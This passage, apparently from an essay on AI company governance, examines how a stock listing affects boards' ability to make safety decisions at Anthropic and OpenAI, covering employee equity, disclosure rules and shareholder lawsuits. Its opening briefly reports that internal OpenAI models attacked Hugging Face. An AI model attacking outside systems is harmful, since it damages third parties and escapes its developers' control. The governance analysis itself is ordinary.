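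Jain said that OpenAI sets an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users and wants development inside the company to be safe. But the models that attacked Hugging Face were internal, so a board should also ask what happens to a model after the company shelves it.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic listed in November 2026, and OpenAI's victory over Musk removed an obstacle to OpenAI doing the same, according to Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*. A listing can strengthen or weaken a board against the people who could resist its decisions.

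Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so a crisis can take away their only chance to cash out. After the company goes public, employees can sell on the open market, usually once a waiting period ends. Suppose an employee with $3 million of shares sells two-thirds of them. If a board decision then halves the share price, the employee loses $500,000 instead of $1.5 million, and so has less reason to fight the decision. But an employee with $2 million in the bank can also afford to resign, which makes a threat to leave more believable.

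Investors' reactions are faster and more visible when a developer is publicly listed. In 2023 it took days for OpenAI's staff to learn what Sam Altman's dismissal might do to the value of their shares. At a listed company, staff and directors would know within minutes of the market opening. A falling share price could frighten the board into reversing a sound decision before anyone had time to understand it.

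Disclosure rules should help outsiders a little. In the US, a listed company has four business days to report the departure of a director or chief executive. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must describe the disagreement. A safety director could therefore make an objection public by resigning over it. The rules don't require the company to publish how directors voted on a model, and a director who stays may have no way to inform the public.

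A listing also makes it much easier to sue over a public benefit corporation's purpose. Shareholders of a listed company need only $2 million of shares to bring such a case. Delaware otherwise requires a 2% stake, which would cost $40 billion at a company worth $2 trillion. An advocacy group could buy $2 million of Anthropic shares, about 24,000 at the offer price, and ask a court to enforce the company's purpose. It would probably lose, because courts give directors wide latitude, but the case might force the company to reveal how its board made its decision.

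Shareholders who care only about returns can also sue, most obviously if the share price falls after an accident or an expensive delay and they believe the company misled them about its risks. Anthropic has some protection if the cause is a delay, because its prospectus warned that it might put its public purpose ahead of profit. A developer that boasted about safety and then had an accident would be in a weaker position, so the threat of these suits may push companies to disclose risks honestly or to promise less.

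The takeover pressure that Hart and Zingales described should have little effect on Anthropic, because the trust and the founders choose its whole board. This protects a cautious board from outside shareholders, but it leaves the founders and staff most able to resist its decisions. If the founders supported a delay, investors could do little except sell. If the founders opposed the delay, the trust's directors would have the votes to insist but would still need people willing to run the company.
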